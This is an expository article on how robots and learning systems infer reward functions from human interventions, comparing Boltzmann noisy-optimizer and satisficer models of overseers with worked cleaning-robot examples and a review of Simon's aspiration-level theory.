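# Human Overseers as Satisficers or Noisy Optimizers: What Machines Can Learn from Interventions

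## How machines learn from being stopped or corrected

Learning from interventions is a family of methods in robotics and machine learning in which a human overseer watches a machine at work, and the machine improves by taking account of when the overseer stops it, corrects it or takes over the controls. Each of these acts is an intervention, and silence is a moment when the overseer could have intervened and did not. The methods appeal to engineers because the overseer does not have to define good behaviour in advance or demonstrate the whole task. But the evidence is crude, because it consists of occasional interventions and a great deal of silence, and the machine's designer has to decide what the silence means.

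Suppose a cleaning robot's work has some value q to its owner, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the owner steps in whenever q falls below 4. If the owner sticks to this rule and does nothing while the robot cleans for an hour, the robot can infer that q is at least 4. It can't tell whether q is 5 or 9, because the owner would do nothing in either case.

Whether the robot should lean towards 9 depends on its model of the owner. Most methods assume the owner is a noisy optimizer, a person who is more likely to choose better options but sometimes chooses a worse one. The owner could instead be a satisficer, the economist Herbert Simon's term for someone who accepts any option that reaches a set level without looking for the best. The tolerance threshold is the level below which the overseer intervenes, which is 4 in this case.

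### Terms from reinforcement learning

Most work on this problem uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. A state describes the agent's situation, such as where a robot is, how much charge it has, and which floors are dirty. An action is something the agent can do in that state. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability, and a trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions that results.

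The reward function gives each behaviour a number for how good it is by the overseer's standards. Usually it scores single steps, and a trajectory's score is the sum over its steps, often with later steps counting a little less. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. The action-value, written Q(s, a), is the total it can expect if it takes action a in state s and behaves as well as possible afterwards. Driving over a wet patch of floor may bring no immediate penalty and still have a low Q, because the robot then leaves tracks down the hall.

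In textbook reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function. Here it exists only in the owner's head, so the robot has to estimate it from what the owner does. This is called reward inference, and it requires a formula that relates what people want to how they act.

### The Boltzmann model

The usual formula has the name of the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. In the version that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use, the probability that a person picks option c from a set of options is

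P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward that option c leads to and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. Only differences in reward matter: add 3 to every option and the probabilities stay put. The parameter β, the "rationality coefficient", controls how strongly the person favours the better options. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows the choices get more reliable, and in the limit the person always picks the best.

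*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes this as the standard model of human decisions in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a system learns a reward function from people's choices between pairs of outputs. It also points out that the usual practice of fixing one β for everybody and everything assumes that people's departures from their own preferences are uniform random noise rather than systematic biases.

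In a simple case of the model, the cleaning robot's owner can either let it carry on, which is worth q, or stop it, which is worth 4. An owner who never made mistakes would press the button exactly when q is below 4, as in the example. Here β is 1, and the robot starts with equal probabilities that its work is worth 2, 5 or 9. To apply Bayes' rule, it multiplies each starting probability by the chance of what it then observed if that value were correct, and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

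| Worth of the work (q) | Probability at the start | Chance of silence at this q | Probability after one silence | Probability after one stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.01 |

If the owner lets the robot continue once without pressing the button, the robot can nearly rule out that the work is worth 2, as one would hope. The silence also makes 9 more likely than 5, but only because a noisy owner would press the button by mistake less often at 9. The two options are close in value when the work is worth 5, so the owner would make that mistake about one time in four, compared with almost never at 9.

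What the robot learns therefore depends heavily on β, which researchers have often treated casually. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier work tends to leave the parameter out, which sets it to 1, or to fix it by rule of thumb. The paper finds that guessing too high does more damage than guessing too low. Suppose the robot's work is worth 9 and the owner presses the button by accident. With β at 1, the robot treats this as a 1-in-150 event. With β at 3, it treats it as a 3-in-10-million event, so a single accidental press leads it to all but rule out the true value.

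Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Assuming too low a β does little harm by comparison, because if a person never errs, the true reward function remains a best fit at any β. In their simulations, estimating β from data beat the default of 1 most clearly when the simulated person was very noisy. The results of a study with seven people also favored estimating β for demonstrations, which the researchers had made awkward to give, and showed no harm from doing so for easy comparisons.

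### Switching off as a choice between two trajectories

The worked example treated the stop button as one of two options, each with a value. This approach was not obvious before 2020. Jeon and colleagues remark that "off" looks like a very sparse signal and that earlier work had not specified how to learn a reward from it.

The method called reward-rational choice has two parts. The first is the set of options the person was choosing from, even if nobody listed them. The second is a "grounding", which maps each option to something the robot could do. The grounding is necessary because a reward function can score trajectories but not button presses. When somebody shoves a robot arm aside, the options are all the shoves the person could have given, and each one maps to the arm's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the position that shove moves the arm to. The correction indicates which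 direction the person preferred, because they chose that shove over all the others.

Switching off has only two options, pressing the button and doing nothing. Pressing it grounds to whatever the robot did up to that moment, followed by sitting still for the rest of the allotted time: "stop here". Doing nothing grounds to the trajectory the robot was going to execute anyway: "carry on". The Boltzmann formula then gives

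P(off) = exp(β · r(stop here)) / [exp(β · r(stop here)) + exp(β · r(carry on))]

If the overseer is close to perfectly rational, a press implies that stopping was at least as good as carrying on, while silence implies only that carrying on was at least as good as stopping. Carrying on may have been excellent, or only slightly better than leaving the robot idle on a half-mopped floor. Neither signal compares the robot's cleaning with what it could have done using another route or brush. If the robot initially considered q equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, one silence from an error-free owner would raise its average estimate from 5 to 7, and the next thousand silences would leave it at 7.

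Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use the same two-trajectory model and measure which reward functions remain possible after feedback from an error-free teacher. Emergency stops left a larger set than demonstrations, comparisons or corrections, both with five pieces of feedback and in the limit of unlimited feedback. The two trajectories behind a stop are identical until the moment of stopping, so the choice between them gives information only about what the robot would have done next on that path, whereas a comparison can involve any two trajectories.

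An exception to the ranking is a grid world with lava, where the machine learned more from stops than from comparisons when feedback was drawn at random. Stops clustered at the lava's edge, so they seem to be good at marking disasters, whereas two randomly chosen trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched lava.

In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) found much the same with simulated overseers. Stops identified the low-reward regions but gave little guidance on desirable behaviour beyond avoidance. They still helped when combined with other feedback. In one grid world, adding stops to ratings raised the learned policy's score from 58.8 to 70.6, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward function scores about 100.

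What a robot infers from an hour of silence depends on how many observations it counts in that hour. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of separate pieces of feedback together, provided each is independent of the others once the reward function is fixed. Suppose the robot counts every minute as a new choice by the owner. With β at 1, each silent minute multiplies the odds of 9 against 5 by about 1.36, so after sixty minutes the odds are nearly a hundred million to one. This is hard to believe, and the likely error is the assumption of independence, since an owner who left the robot alone at 3:10 has probably not reconsidered the decision at 3:11.

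Ghosal and colleagues treat the whole run as a single choice. Their overseer sees the planned trajectory and picks a stopping time, so silence means the overseer chose the complete run over every shortened version. Baur and colleagues borrow from survival statistics and record a run without a stop as "right-censored", meaning that no stop came before the recording ended and one might have come later. But their model makes a stop more likely the further the robot's actions have fallen short of the best ones available, so a long silence is still evidence that the robot's actions are close to the best.

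### Silence as "good enough"

On a rival reading, an overseer's silence means only that the machine's behavior is acceptable, not that it is better than the alternatives. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) had a human expert supervise a self-driving rally car. They assumed that the expert regards a certain set of states and actions as good enough. The expert leaves the car alone while it stays inside that set, even where the expert would have steered differently, and takes over to bring it back when it leaves.

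An acceptable set contains all behaviours at or above the tolerance threshold. The learner fits a score to each state and action, and when the overseer doesn't intervene, the score only has to fall on the acceptable side of a fixed cutoff. The cutoff is arbitrary, and Spencer and colleagues set it at zero. The learner therefore finds the boundary between good and bad behaviour, but not how good any behaviour is. Spencer and colleagues defend this on practical grounds. In driving or handling objects, several ways of doing the job are acceptable, and the user "doesn't really care to distinguish" between them.

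With this kind of owner, the chance of silence in the cleaning robot example is 0 if the work is worth 2 and 1 if it is worth 5 or 9. One silence therefore rules out 2 and leaves 5 and 9 with a probability of one half each. Further silence doesn't change these probabilities, so even after an hour the robot doesn't reach the earlier odds of a hundred million to one.

Recent work also uses the "good enough" reading. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) applies it to an automated driving function and treats states where the operator doesn't intervene as ones where the system drove well enough for the operator to accept.

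Some methods mix the satisficer and noisy-optimizer readings. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, imagine a household robot loading a dishwasher and write that a user's choice not to intervene means the robot's actions "were already good enough". But in their formula, the user probably steps in when the action they would take themselves beats what they expect from the robot by more than c, the effort of intervening. An owner who could clean to a standard of 9, and who rates the effort of getting up at 5, will more often than not step in when she expects less than 4 from the robot. This is the same cut-off as the satisficer's, but if she doesn't step in, that now means the robot's expected work is not far enough below her own to justify the effort, rather than that it is good enough. Jeon and colleagues start instead from the noisy optimizer's Boltzmann formula and give a maximum-entropy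 argument that it describes a satisficer.

Real people do not always behave as either model assumes. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, Loftin et al. (2014) found through user studies that trainers follow a variety of strategies. For some trainers, a lack of feedback indicates whether an action was correct or incorrect, and a learner that interprets it accurately can learn significantly faster. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) compared the common models with records of people supervising a simulated robot and concluded that the models do not match how people intervene in practice.

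The cleaning robot now raises two questions. The first is what it can learn, and in particular whether any number of stops and silences could show it that its work is worth 9 rather than 5. The second is what it will do with what it learns. Spencer and colleagues say they want a controller good enough to avoid intervention, and a robot whose work is worth 5 already meets that standard.

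## Satisficing and aspiration levels in theories of human choice

The owner who steps in whenever the cleaning robot's work falls below 4 follows a kind of rule that economists and psychologists have studied since the 1950s, mostly in people choosing something for themselves, such as a house, a job or a chess move. Their theories deal with where such a level comes from, whether it changes, and whether the person cares about differences above it.

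### Simon's model

When Simon published *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* in 1955, economists usually assumed that a person knows the options, can put a value on every outcome, and picks the option with the highest value. Simon objected that there was no evidence that people perform these computations in choices that are at all complex. He proposed simplifications that someone with limited knowledge and computing power could manage.

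Simon's main simplification replaces the full scale of values with two, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory. In his example, a house seller would be satisfied with any price above $15,000. Simon calls this boundary the aspiration level, a term from psychology. The seller has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, and sells to the first buyer who offers more than that.

Satisficing saves a great deal of work. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. A player who looks for a good move rather than the best one can stop at the first move they find that leads to a clearly won position. In the two positions Simon tried, this meant examining fewer than 100 lines of play.

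The two-valued scale gives both $16,000 and $25,000 a 1, though the seller would surely rather have $25,000. Simon had more than one explanation. If offers come one at a time, the seller never has to choose between these two, and the scale only determines when to stop. Alternatively, the scale may approximate a finer one on which money beyond a certain point adds little. The difference matters for the cleaning robot. An owner who uses the scale only to decide when to stop could strongly prefer a 9 to a 5 and still accept the 5, while one who gains little above a certain point would hardly care which they got. Both owners would leave the robot alone.

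Simon suggested, as a "vague principle", that the aspiration level rises when a person finds satisfactory options easily and falls when they are hard to find. Fewer options qualify as the level rises, and at least one eventually qualifies if it keeps falling. A more persistent person may instead keep the level fixed and search more widely. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, condense the model into three steps: set a level, search until an option meets it, and if none does within a fixed period, change the level by some amount and search again.

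Simon introduced the word "satisficing" a year later, in a 1956 paper. According to Artinger and colleagues, he showed there that an organism with very limited cognitive abilities could survive by using a rule of this kind, provided the rule suited its environment.

### Several goals without a common scale

People often want several things that they can't easily trade off against each other. Simon gives the example of someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of work and prestige. He proposed setting a separate level for each and counting a job as satisfactory only if it meets them all.

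The economist Reinhard Selten, at first with Heinz Sauermann, developed this idea into aspiration adaptation theory. In *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, Selten (2011) explains the theory using a firm with two goals, profit and market share, and no exchange rate between them. Each goal has a scale of possible levels, and the firm ranks its goals by urgency. From a feasible starting point, it tries to raise the most urgent goal by one step. If that is infeasible, it tries the next goal. When it can't raise any goal, it stops and carries out the plan. A firm that starts with infeasible aspirations lowers one of them step by step until the plan becomes feasible, and then tries to move up again.

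The robot's owner could plan its cleaning routine this way. Suppose cleanliness and quiet each have levels from 1 to 5, and a routine is feasible if the two levels total at most 6. Starting from 2 and 2, an owner who finds cleanliness more urgent ends with cleanliness at 4 and quiet at 2, while one who finds quiet more urgent ends with the reverse. The theory has no scale for comparing the two results. Both owners keep going after finding a feasible routine, so they are more demanding than Simon's house seller, who stops at the first good offer.

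Selten reports tests of the theory in two computer tasks. In one, participants ran a monopoly for fifty periods, knowing which factors influenced which but not by how much. In the other, they ran a financial institution that faced rare but severe crises. Participants chose their own goals and aspiration levels, and the software showed them what was feasible. They had more than one goal at the end of 92% of periods in the monopoly task and 91% in the financial one. They mostly changed one level at a time, as the theory predicts. Selten scored the predictions by their hit rate minus the share of all possible moves that they allowed, which penalizes vague predictions, and the scores were still high.

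This is good evidence for the pattern of adjustment, but the pattern was partly due to the software, which required explicit goals and checked whether they were feasible. In the financial task, a control group set investments directly, without stating goals, and took on more risk as time passed without a crisis. Participants who set goals kept their risk steadier. Having to state an aspiration level may therefore change what people do, as well as reveal what they wanted.

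### Firms and organizational slack

Richard Cyert and James March applied Simon's ideas to companies in their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. In their account, a firm's aspiration level depends on its earlier levels, its own recent performance and the performance of comparable firms. If these three factors have equal weight, a firm that aimed for a 10% return, earned 14% and saw its rivals earn 12% would aim for 12% next. A firm that misses its target first looks for a solution close to the problem. Artinger and colleagues note that it searches more widely only if this fails.

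Cyert and March also introduced organizational slack, the difference between a firm's resources and the payments needed to keep its workers, managers, owners and other members from leaving. A firm that meets its targets has little reason to look for savings, so slack builds up in good years as spare staff and generous budgets. In a bad year the firm misses its target, starts looking, and finds savings it could have made all along. An outsider who took its costs in a good year as the lowest it could manage would be wrong, because the firm hadn't been trying to find out how low they could go.

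### Testing whether people satisfice

An observer can't easily tell from people's final choices whether they satisfice. In slides for a course at Columbia University, the economist Mark Dean notes that the satisficing model can fit any set of choices if the order of search can vary. Every option could have been above the person's aspiration level, and the person could have taken whichever they saw first. The cleaning robot has the same problem when its owner doesn't intervene, since any threshold below the worst work she has tolerated fits her record equally well.

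Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, got around this by recording how choices changed while people were still thinking. Each option was a sum of money written as a string of additions and subtractions, so participants had to calculate its value. The strings had either three or seven operations, and each set held 10, 20 or 40 options, giving six versions of the task. Participants could change their selection at any time. Their pay depended on their selection at a random moment, so they had a reason to switch as soon as they found something better.

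Participants often missed the best option. But they generally switched from lower to higher amounts, as people would who examined the options one by one and kept the best so far. Most of them also stopped when they reached a satisfactory level. The experimenters' estimates of that level, in dollars, were:

| Operations in each string | Set of 10 options | Set of 20 options | Set of 40 options |
|---|---|---|---|
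| Three | 9.54 | 11.18 | 15.54 |
| Seven | 6.36 | 9.95 | 10.84 |

People settled for less when the arithmetic was harder, which makes sense if checking another option takes effort. They also held out for more when there were more options. A simple model of search costs doesn't predict this, because the next option is equally worth checking whether five or thirty-five others remain after it. The results also don't fit a person who carries the same threshold from task to task, because the highest estimated threshold is more than twice the lowest.

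Researchers can also test for satisficing by recording what people look at. Dean (2017) notes that a satisficer should choose the last option examined, unless they have examined them all, and should be more likely to stop after seeing a good one. Someone who decides beforehand to look at five options would show neither pattern. Artinger and colleagues review an eye-tracking study of people choosing instant noodles, in which a model with a separate aspiration level for each attribute predicted the data much better than a utility model. However, after finding a satisfactory packet, the shoppers kept looking for a while to check their choice.

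A laboratory experiment on job search gives stronger evidence against fixed thresholds. Brown, Flinn and Schotter (2009) kept conditions the same throughout, so anyone maximizing their payoff would have had a constant minimum acceptable wage. Participants' minimum fell sharply as they searched. The researchers considered whether people were responding to the costs they had already run up, or whether how unpleasant searching felt changed as time went on. Their data favoured the second explanation.

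Some people seem to keep a fixed aspiration level. Artinger and colleagues describe their earlier study of taxi drivers, in which simple rules, such as stopping after a set number of hours or a set income, predicted when most drivers would end their shifts better than utility models did. A machine that learns from people therefore can't assume either that their aspiration levels stay fixed or that they drift.

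### Is satisficing only optimal stopping?

The main objection is that a maximizer would behave in much the same way as a satisficer. If looking at options takes time, effort or money, a maximizer does better to stop before seeing them all, and the best stopping rule is often a threshold.

Suppose the values of options are uniformly distributed between 0 and 10, and looking at each new option subtracts c from a person's total. For someone who already has an option worth r, one more look adds (10 − r)²/20 on average, before subtracting c. A maximizer stops when this gain no longer exceeds c, so the threshold is 8 if c is 0.2 and 4 if c is 1.8. A person who takes the first option worth 4 or more could therefore be a satisficer with an aspiration level of 4 or a maximizer for whom c is 1.8.

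Simon knew this, and in an appendix to the 1955 paper he worked out the best acceptance prices for his house seller. Each day's price should equal what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offer and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose each day's best offer is equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and the seller must sell by the third day. The last day's offer averages $15,000, so that is the acceptance price on day two. Half the time, the day-two offer will be above that price, averaging $17,500, and the other half the seller will wait and expect $15,000. Refusing on day one is therefore worth an average of $16,250, which is that day's acceptance price.

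To do this calculation, the seller needs to know the distribution of offers on every later day. Simon thought real sellers rarely know this much and would instead start with a high price, watch the offers come in and adjust gradually, "without ever making probability calculations".

In both theories people use thresholds, but the theories differ on where the thresholds come from and how they change. An optimal stopper's threshold depends on the available options, the resources that search takes and the time left, and changes only when these change or the person learns more about them. In Simon's theory, the threshold changes with success and failure. Cyert and March's firms also adjust their thresholds to rivals' results, whether or not those results indicate what the firm itself could achieve.

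Used-car prices show how this difference can matter. In a study that Artinger and colleagues summarize, Artinger and Gigerenzer found that a standard economic equilibrium model fitted the average price and the spread of prices across the market, but did not predict how dealers changed the price of an individual car. Nearly all dealers used some form of aspiration level, and most cut the price by about 3% if the car hadn't sold after 24 days. As a result, two almost identical cars on the same lot could have different prices because one had been there longer.

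But moving thresholds don't show whether people are satisficing or optimizing, because an optimal threshold can fall too, as it does for the house seller with a deadline. The job-search experiment had no such change in conditions, but the explanation proposed for it, a changing subjective cost of time, is consistent with maximizing. If a theorist can choose whatever costs fit the data, optimal stopping can explain almost any path of thresholds, so a proper test would have to measure the costs separately. Artinger and colleagues also cite experiments in which people came close to the optimal rule after a chance to learn from experience.

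Artinger and colleagues think that how well satisficing does compared with optimizing depends on the situation. Satisficing usually does worse when people know the options and the probabilities. When they can't know these things, or the calculation is too large to finish, there may be no optimal rule to follow, and a simple threshold can do very well.

The objection matters for inferring preferences even if it is only sometimes right. The optimal stopper with a threshold of 4 still prefers 9 to 5, and would swap a 5 for a 9 if one turned up without further search. So a person's use of a threshold is not by itself evidence that they are indifferent among the options above it.

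### When nothing is good enough

Simon's chooser lowers the level when nothing meets it. A model called risk-sensitive satisficing shows what can happen otherwise. It deals with a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks from several options that pay 1 or 0 with unknown probabilities. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, give each option the score

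n × (average reward so far − aspiration level)

where n is the number of times the agent has tried it. The agent always takes the option with the highest score.

In their example, the agent has tried option A seven times, with an average reward of 0.4, and option B twice, with an average of 0.6. At an aspiration level of 0.7, both fall short. A scores −2.1 and B scores −0.2, so the agent explores by trying B, which it knows less about. At a level of 0.3, both are satisfactory, with scores of 0.7 and 0.6, and the agent plays safe by sticking with A, even though B has done better so far.

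Tamatsukuri and Takahashi prove that if any option's true average is above the aspiration level, the agent eventually settles on satisfactory options, which may not include the best one. But if the level lies between the true averages of the best option and the runner-up, only the best option is satisfactory, so the satisficer ends up optimizing.

*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) shows that the agent behaves as if it estimated each option's value by mixing the observed average with the aspiration level. The larger an option's share of the trials, the more its observed average counts. In one simulation, the aspiration level was 0.6, and the agent had to alternate for 100 trials between an option that gave a reward 20% of the time and one that did so 80% of the time. Once free to choose, it dropped the worse option. By the formula, its estimate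 for that option was then about 0.4 and gradually rose back towards 0.6 as it made more trials of the other option, although it had forgotten none of its data.

When the aspiration level is above every option's average reward, this agent never settles on one option. Each trial changes the chosen option's score by the reward minus the level, so even the best option's score tends to fall with use until it drops below another's and the agent switches. With a level of 1 and three options that give a reward of 1 on 80%, 50% and 20% of trials and otherwise nothing, the agent eventually divides its trials in proportion to 1/0.2, 1/0.5 and 1/0.8, or about 61%, 24% and 15%. Its average reward is about 0.64 per trial, compared with 0.8 if it always chose the best option.

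Shinriki and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with eight options and the aspiration level set at 1. The agent's regret, the total reward it lost by not always taking the best option, grew linearly. They then let the level fall towards the average reward of the best option found so far as evidence built up that the others were worse. This rule reduced regret and gives Simon's vague principle a precise form. The researchers have not compared the model with human or animal behaviour, so the simulations show why lowering an unreachable level helps, but not that people do it this way.

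### From choosing to overseeing

The people in these theories search among options, whereas the robot's owner watches one stream of behaviour and decides whether to let it continue. If she does nothing, she gets whatever the robot is doing, while a house seller who does nothing still has an unsold house. Her silence is also less final than accepting an offer, because she can still step in a minute later.

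The two-valued judgement applies easily to the robot's owner, who can find its work acceptable or not without grading it further. The account of search is harder to apply. A seller who refuses an offer can wait for another, so the right threshold depends on what other buyers might pay. If the owner refuses the robot's work, she usually has to do the job herself or leave it undone. Her threshold then depends on how good that outcome would be and how much effort it would take, as in Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula for the household robot.

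Her tolerance threshold can therefore lie below her aspiration level. She may hope for work worth 7 but tolerate anything above 4, because improving it isn't worth getting up from the sofa. Simon's seller has no such gap, since the seller refuses any offer below the aspiration level.

The idea that aspiration levels change could apply in part to overseers. A robot's owner can't learn how easy it is to find a better robot just by watching the one she has, but she can get used to good work and become less tolerant of bad work, or compare her robot with the one next door. We would need data on interventions to tell whether overseers' aspiration levels do change in these ways.

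Separate aspiration levels for separate goals describe oversight well, but they make interventions harder for the robot to interpret. An owner with one level for cleanliness and another for noise will stop a robot that is too loud, however clean the floor is. The robot can't tell from the stop alone which level it has missed. If it adds both goals into a single reward, it may conclude that a still cleaner floor would make up for the noise.

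A threshold that the robot cannot reach also causes a problem. If the owner insists on 9.5 and the robot can manage 9 at best, she will stop it every time. She then responds the same way to work at 5 and work at 9, just as she did when her threshold was 4 and she never stopped it.

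## Whether a noisy optimizer is already a satisficer

So far the cleaning robot's owner has been either a satisficer or a noisy optimizer. Jeon and colleagues argue that the two are the same. If they are right, the robot can keep using the Boltzmann formula for an owner who only wants her floors to be good enough, without a separate model of her tolerance threshold.

### The maximum-entropy argument

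Jeon and colleagues turn Simon's idea of settling for a satisfactory option into a condition on a person's average reward. If the best available option is worth r_max, the person's choices are worth r_max − ε on average, where ε is the shortfall.

Many probability distributions over the options have this average. To pick one, Jeon and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes applied to problems of this kind in 1957. The entropy of a distribution is

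H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads probability over the options, and it is highest when all of them are equally likely. The maximum entropy principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the known facts, because any other choice would assume something beyond those facts.

Maximizing H while holding the average reward fixed gives

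log p(c) = β · r(c) + constant

where β is the multiplier that enforces the condition on the average. Taking exponentials of both sides makes p(c) proportional to exp(β · r(c)), which is the Boltzmann formula. The average reward rises steadily with β, so each ε corresponds to exactly one β. If the person does worse than chance, β is negative and the worse options are the more likely ones. Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality "are in fact equivalent".

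### Every choice or only the average

The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion depends on how Jeon and colleagues formalized Simon's satisficer. They describe a satisficer as someone who picks an option above a threshold, which is a condition on every option the person accepts. They then require only that the person's average reward equal the threshold. A person can meet this requirement while often accepting options far below the threshold, as long as better ones offset them.

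Applying maximum entropy to Simon's own condition gives a different result. Every option below the threshold has probability zero. Nothing else is known about the remaining options, so entropy is highest when they are all equally likely, with no preference for the better ones.

Suppose a person chooses among three options worth 0, 5 and 10, and the threshold is 5.

| Worth of the option | Satisficer with a threshold of 5 | Boltzmann, average reward 5 | Boltzmann, average reward 7.5 |
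|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

The appendix sets the Boltzmann person's average equal to the threshold, which makes that person choose completely at random and take the worthless option a third of the time. A fairer comparison might match the satisficer's actual average of 7.5, which requires a β of about 0.17. The Boltzmann person then still takes the worthless option about one time in nine and chooses 10 more than twice as often as 5, while the satisficer never takes the worthless option and chooses 5 and 10 equally often.

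Lowering the threshold to 4 makes the translation look even stranger, because the Boltzmann distribution with an average of 4 has a negative β. It gives the three options, from worst to best, probabilities of about 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24. The person has become only slightly more tolerant but is now modeled as seeking out bad options. Requiring an average of at least 4 would avoid this, but the person would again be modeled as choosing at random.

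Jeon and colleagues could reply that they define a satisficing agent as one whose choices are close enough to optimal in expectation. The equivalence holds under that definition, but an overseer may object to a single bad outcome even when the average is good. A robot that floods the kitchen on Monday and cleans perfectly on Tuesday may do well enough on average, but its owner will still have stopped it on Monday. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) stays closer to Simon by calling a trajectory acceptable only if its own cost is below the threshold. It notes that inferring a reward function under which demonstrations look near-optimal gives no useful guarantee of this kind for each demonstration. Shinriki and colleagues also reject the idea that satisficing is just a less demanding approximation to optimizing, since a satisficer aims for a range of outcomes and behaves differently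 once inside it.

The two models coincide in one case. When stopping the robot is worth 4, an owner who never makes mistakes and a satisficer with a threshold of 4 use the button in the same way. But when choosing among the options worth 0, 5 and 10, the error-free optimizer always takes 10, while the satisficer takes 5 half the time. They agree about the button because there are only two options, and one is worth exactly the threshold.

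### Reasons to keep the Boltzmann model

The Boltzmann model has other defences that don't depend on the equivalence, including ease of use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, discusses the model's two-option form, the Bradley–Terry model. With this form, training a reward model on comparisons becomes logistic regression on differences in reward, a standard statistical method. The book recommends treating the formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, useful for its simplicity, rather than as a full account of why preferences vary.

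The formula also helps because it gives every choice some probability, so one slip by the owner can't rule out the truth. If the owner is on the phone and fails to stop work worth 2, a robot that assumes a strict threshold of 4 will conclude that the work is worth at least 4, and no later evidence can correct that conclusion. Anyone who uses a threshold model on real data therefore has to add some noise to it.

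*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) cites the model's record in explaining how people place bets and look at advertisements, as well as a derivation by Ortega and Braun that starts from limited resources. In the derivation, a person begins indifferent among the options and has a fixed amount of effort, represented by β, for finding out which are good. The Boltzmann formula describes the best use of that effort. This is closer to Simon's motivation than the condition on the average is, because thinking takes effort. But the person still has no level at which they stop searching, and they use any extra effort to find something better.

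Cundy and Filan also mention that the formula counts every copy of an option separately, a known fault that goes back to a 1960 objection by the economist Gérard Debreu about irrelevant alternatives. In the example with an average of 7.5, if there were ten options worth 0 instead of one and β stayed the same, the Boltzmann person would take a worthless option 57% of the time instead of 12%, while the satisficer would still never take one.

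### When many satisficers look like one noisy optimizer

The best argument for the Boltzmann model may be that robots often learn from data pooled from many people. People have different thresholds, and a crowd of satisficers can behave on average just like a noisy optimizer. The following population reproduces the last column of the earlier table, even though each person is a strict satisficer who is equally likely to choose any acceptable option.

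| Group | Share of people | Chance of choosing 0 | Chance of choosing 5 | Chance of choosing 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept anything | 35% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Accept 5 or better | 30% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accept only 10 | 35% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Whole population | 100% | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.62 |

The same construction works for any number of options, as long as the better options are more popular. An analyst who saw only the totals could not distinguish this population from a group of identical Boltzmann choosers.

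The same can happen with stop buttons. Suppose owners' thresholds follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails, centred on 4 with a scale of 1. The share of owners who leave the robot alone is then 12% when its work is worth 2, 73% when it is worth 5 and 99% when it is worth 9. The Boltzmann formula gave the same probabilities for a single owner with a β of 1. A robot that a stranger leaves alone once can therefore use the formula safely even if all owners are satisficers.

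If this owner's threshold is fixed and the robot's work hasn't changed, her silences after the first add no evidence, and the odds of 9 against 5 stay at about 1.36 to 1. Counting each silent minute as new evidence would be right only if her threshold changed at random from minute to minute. The designer therefore has to know how much thresholds vary between people and how much they vary within one person over time.

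The range of thresholds also matters. If all owners have thresholds between 3 and 5, the share who stay silent rises gradually over that range, reaches 100% at 5, and stays there. Work worth 5 and work worth 9 then produce the same data, even with many owners.

Pooled comparisons cause a similar problem for language models. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that we can't identify a mix of people from their pooled choices between pairs of outputs. Identifying the mix requires rankings of at least three outputs. Whether to press a stop button is also a choice between two options, so we are unlikely to learn more about the people making that choice from the total number of stops.

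### How much a wrong model costs

A model of human behaviour is misspecified if people don't behave as it assumes. Using such a model would matter little if it still led to roughly the right reward function. Researchers have studied this mainly in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, usually demonstrations of a task.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate with unlimited data. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model is guaranteed to find the right optimal behaviour if and only if, in every situation, the person takes the best actions more often than any others. The person's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. Getting the complete ranking of policies right is much harder, and requires the person to follow the Boltzmann formula with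 some value of β. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no error.

The satisficer in the three-option example fails even the generous condition, because she chooses 5 as often as 10. A Boltzmann learner would infer that the two are equally good. If she takes the first acceptable option she sees, and sees the 5 first 70% of the time, the learner would infer that she prefers 5 to 10, even though her choices between them reflect only the order in which she looked. The mixed population in the last table does meet the condition, since 10 is its most common choice, so pooling can correct this error.

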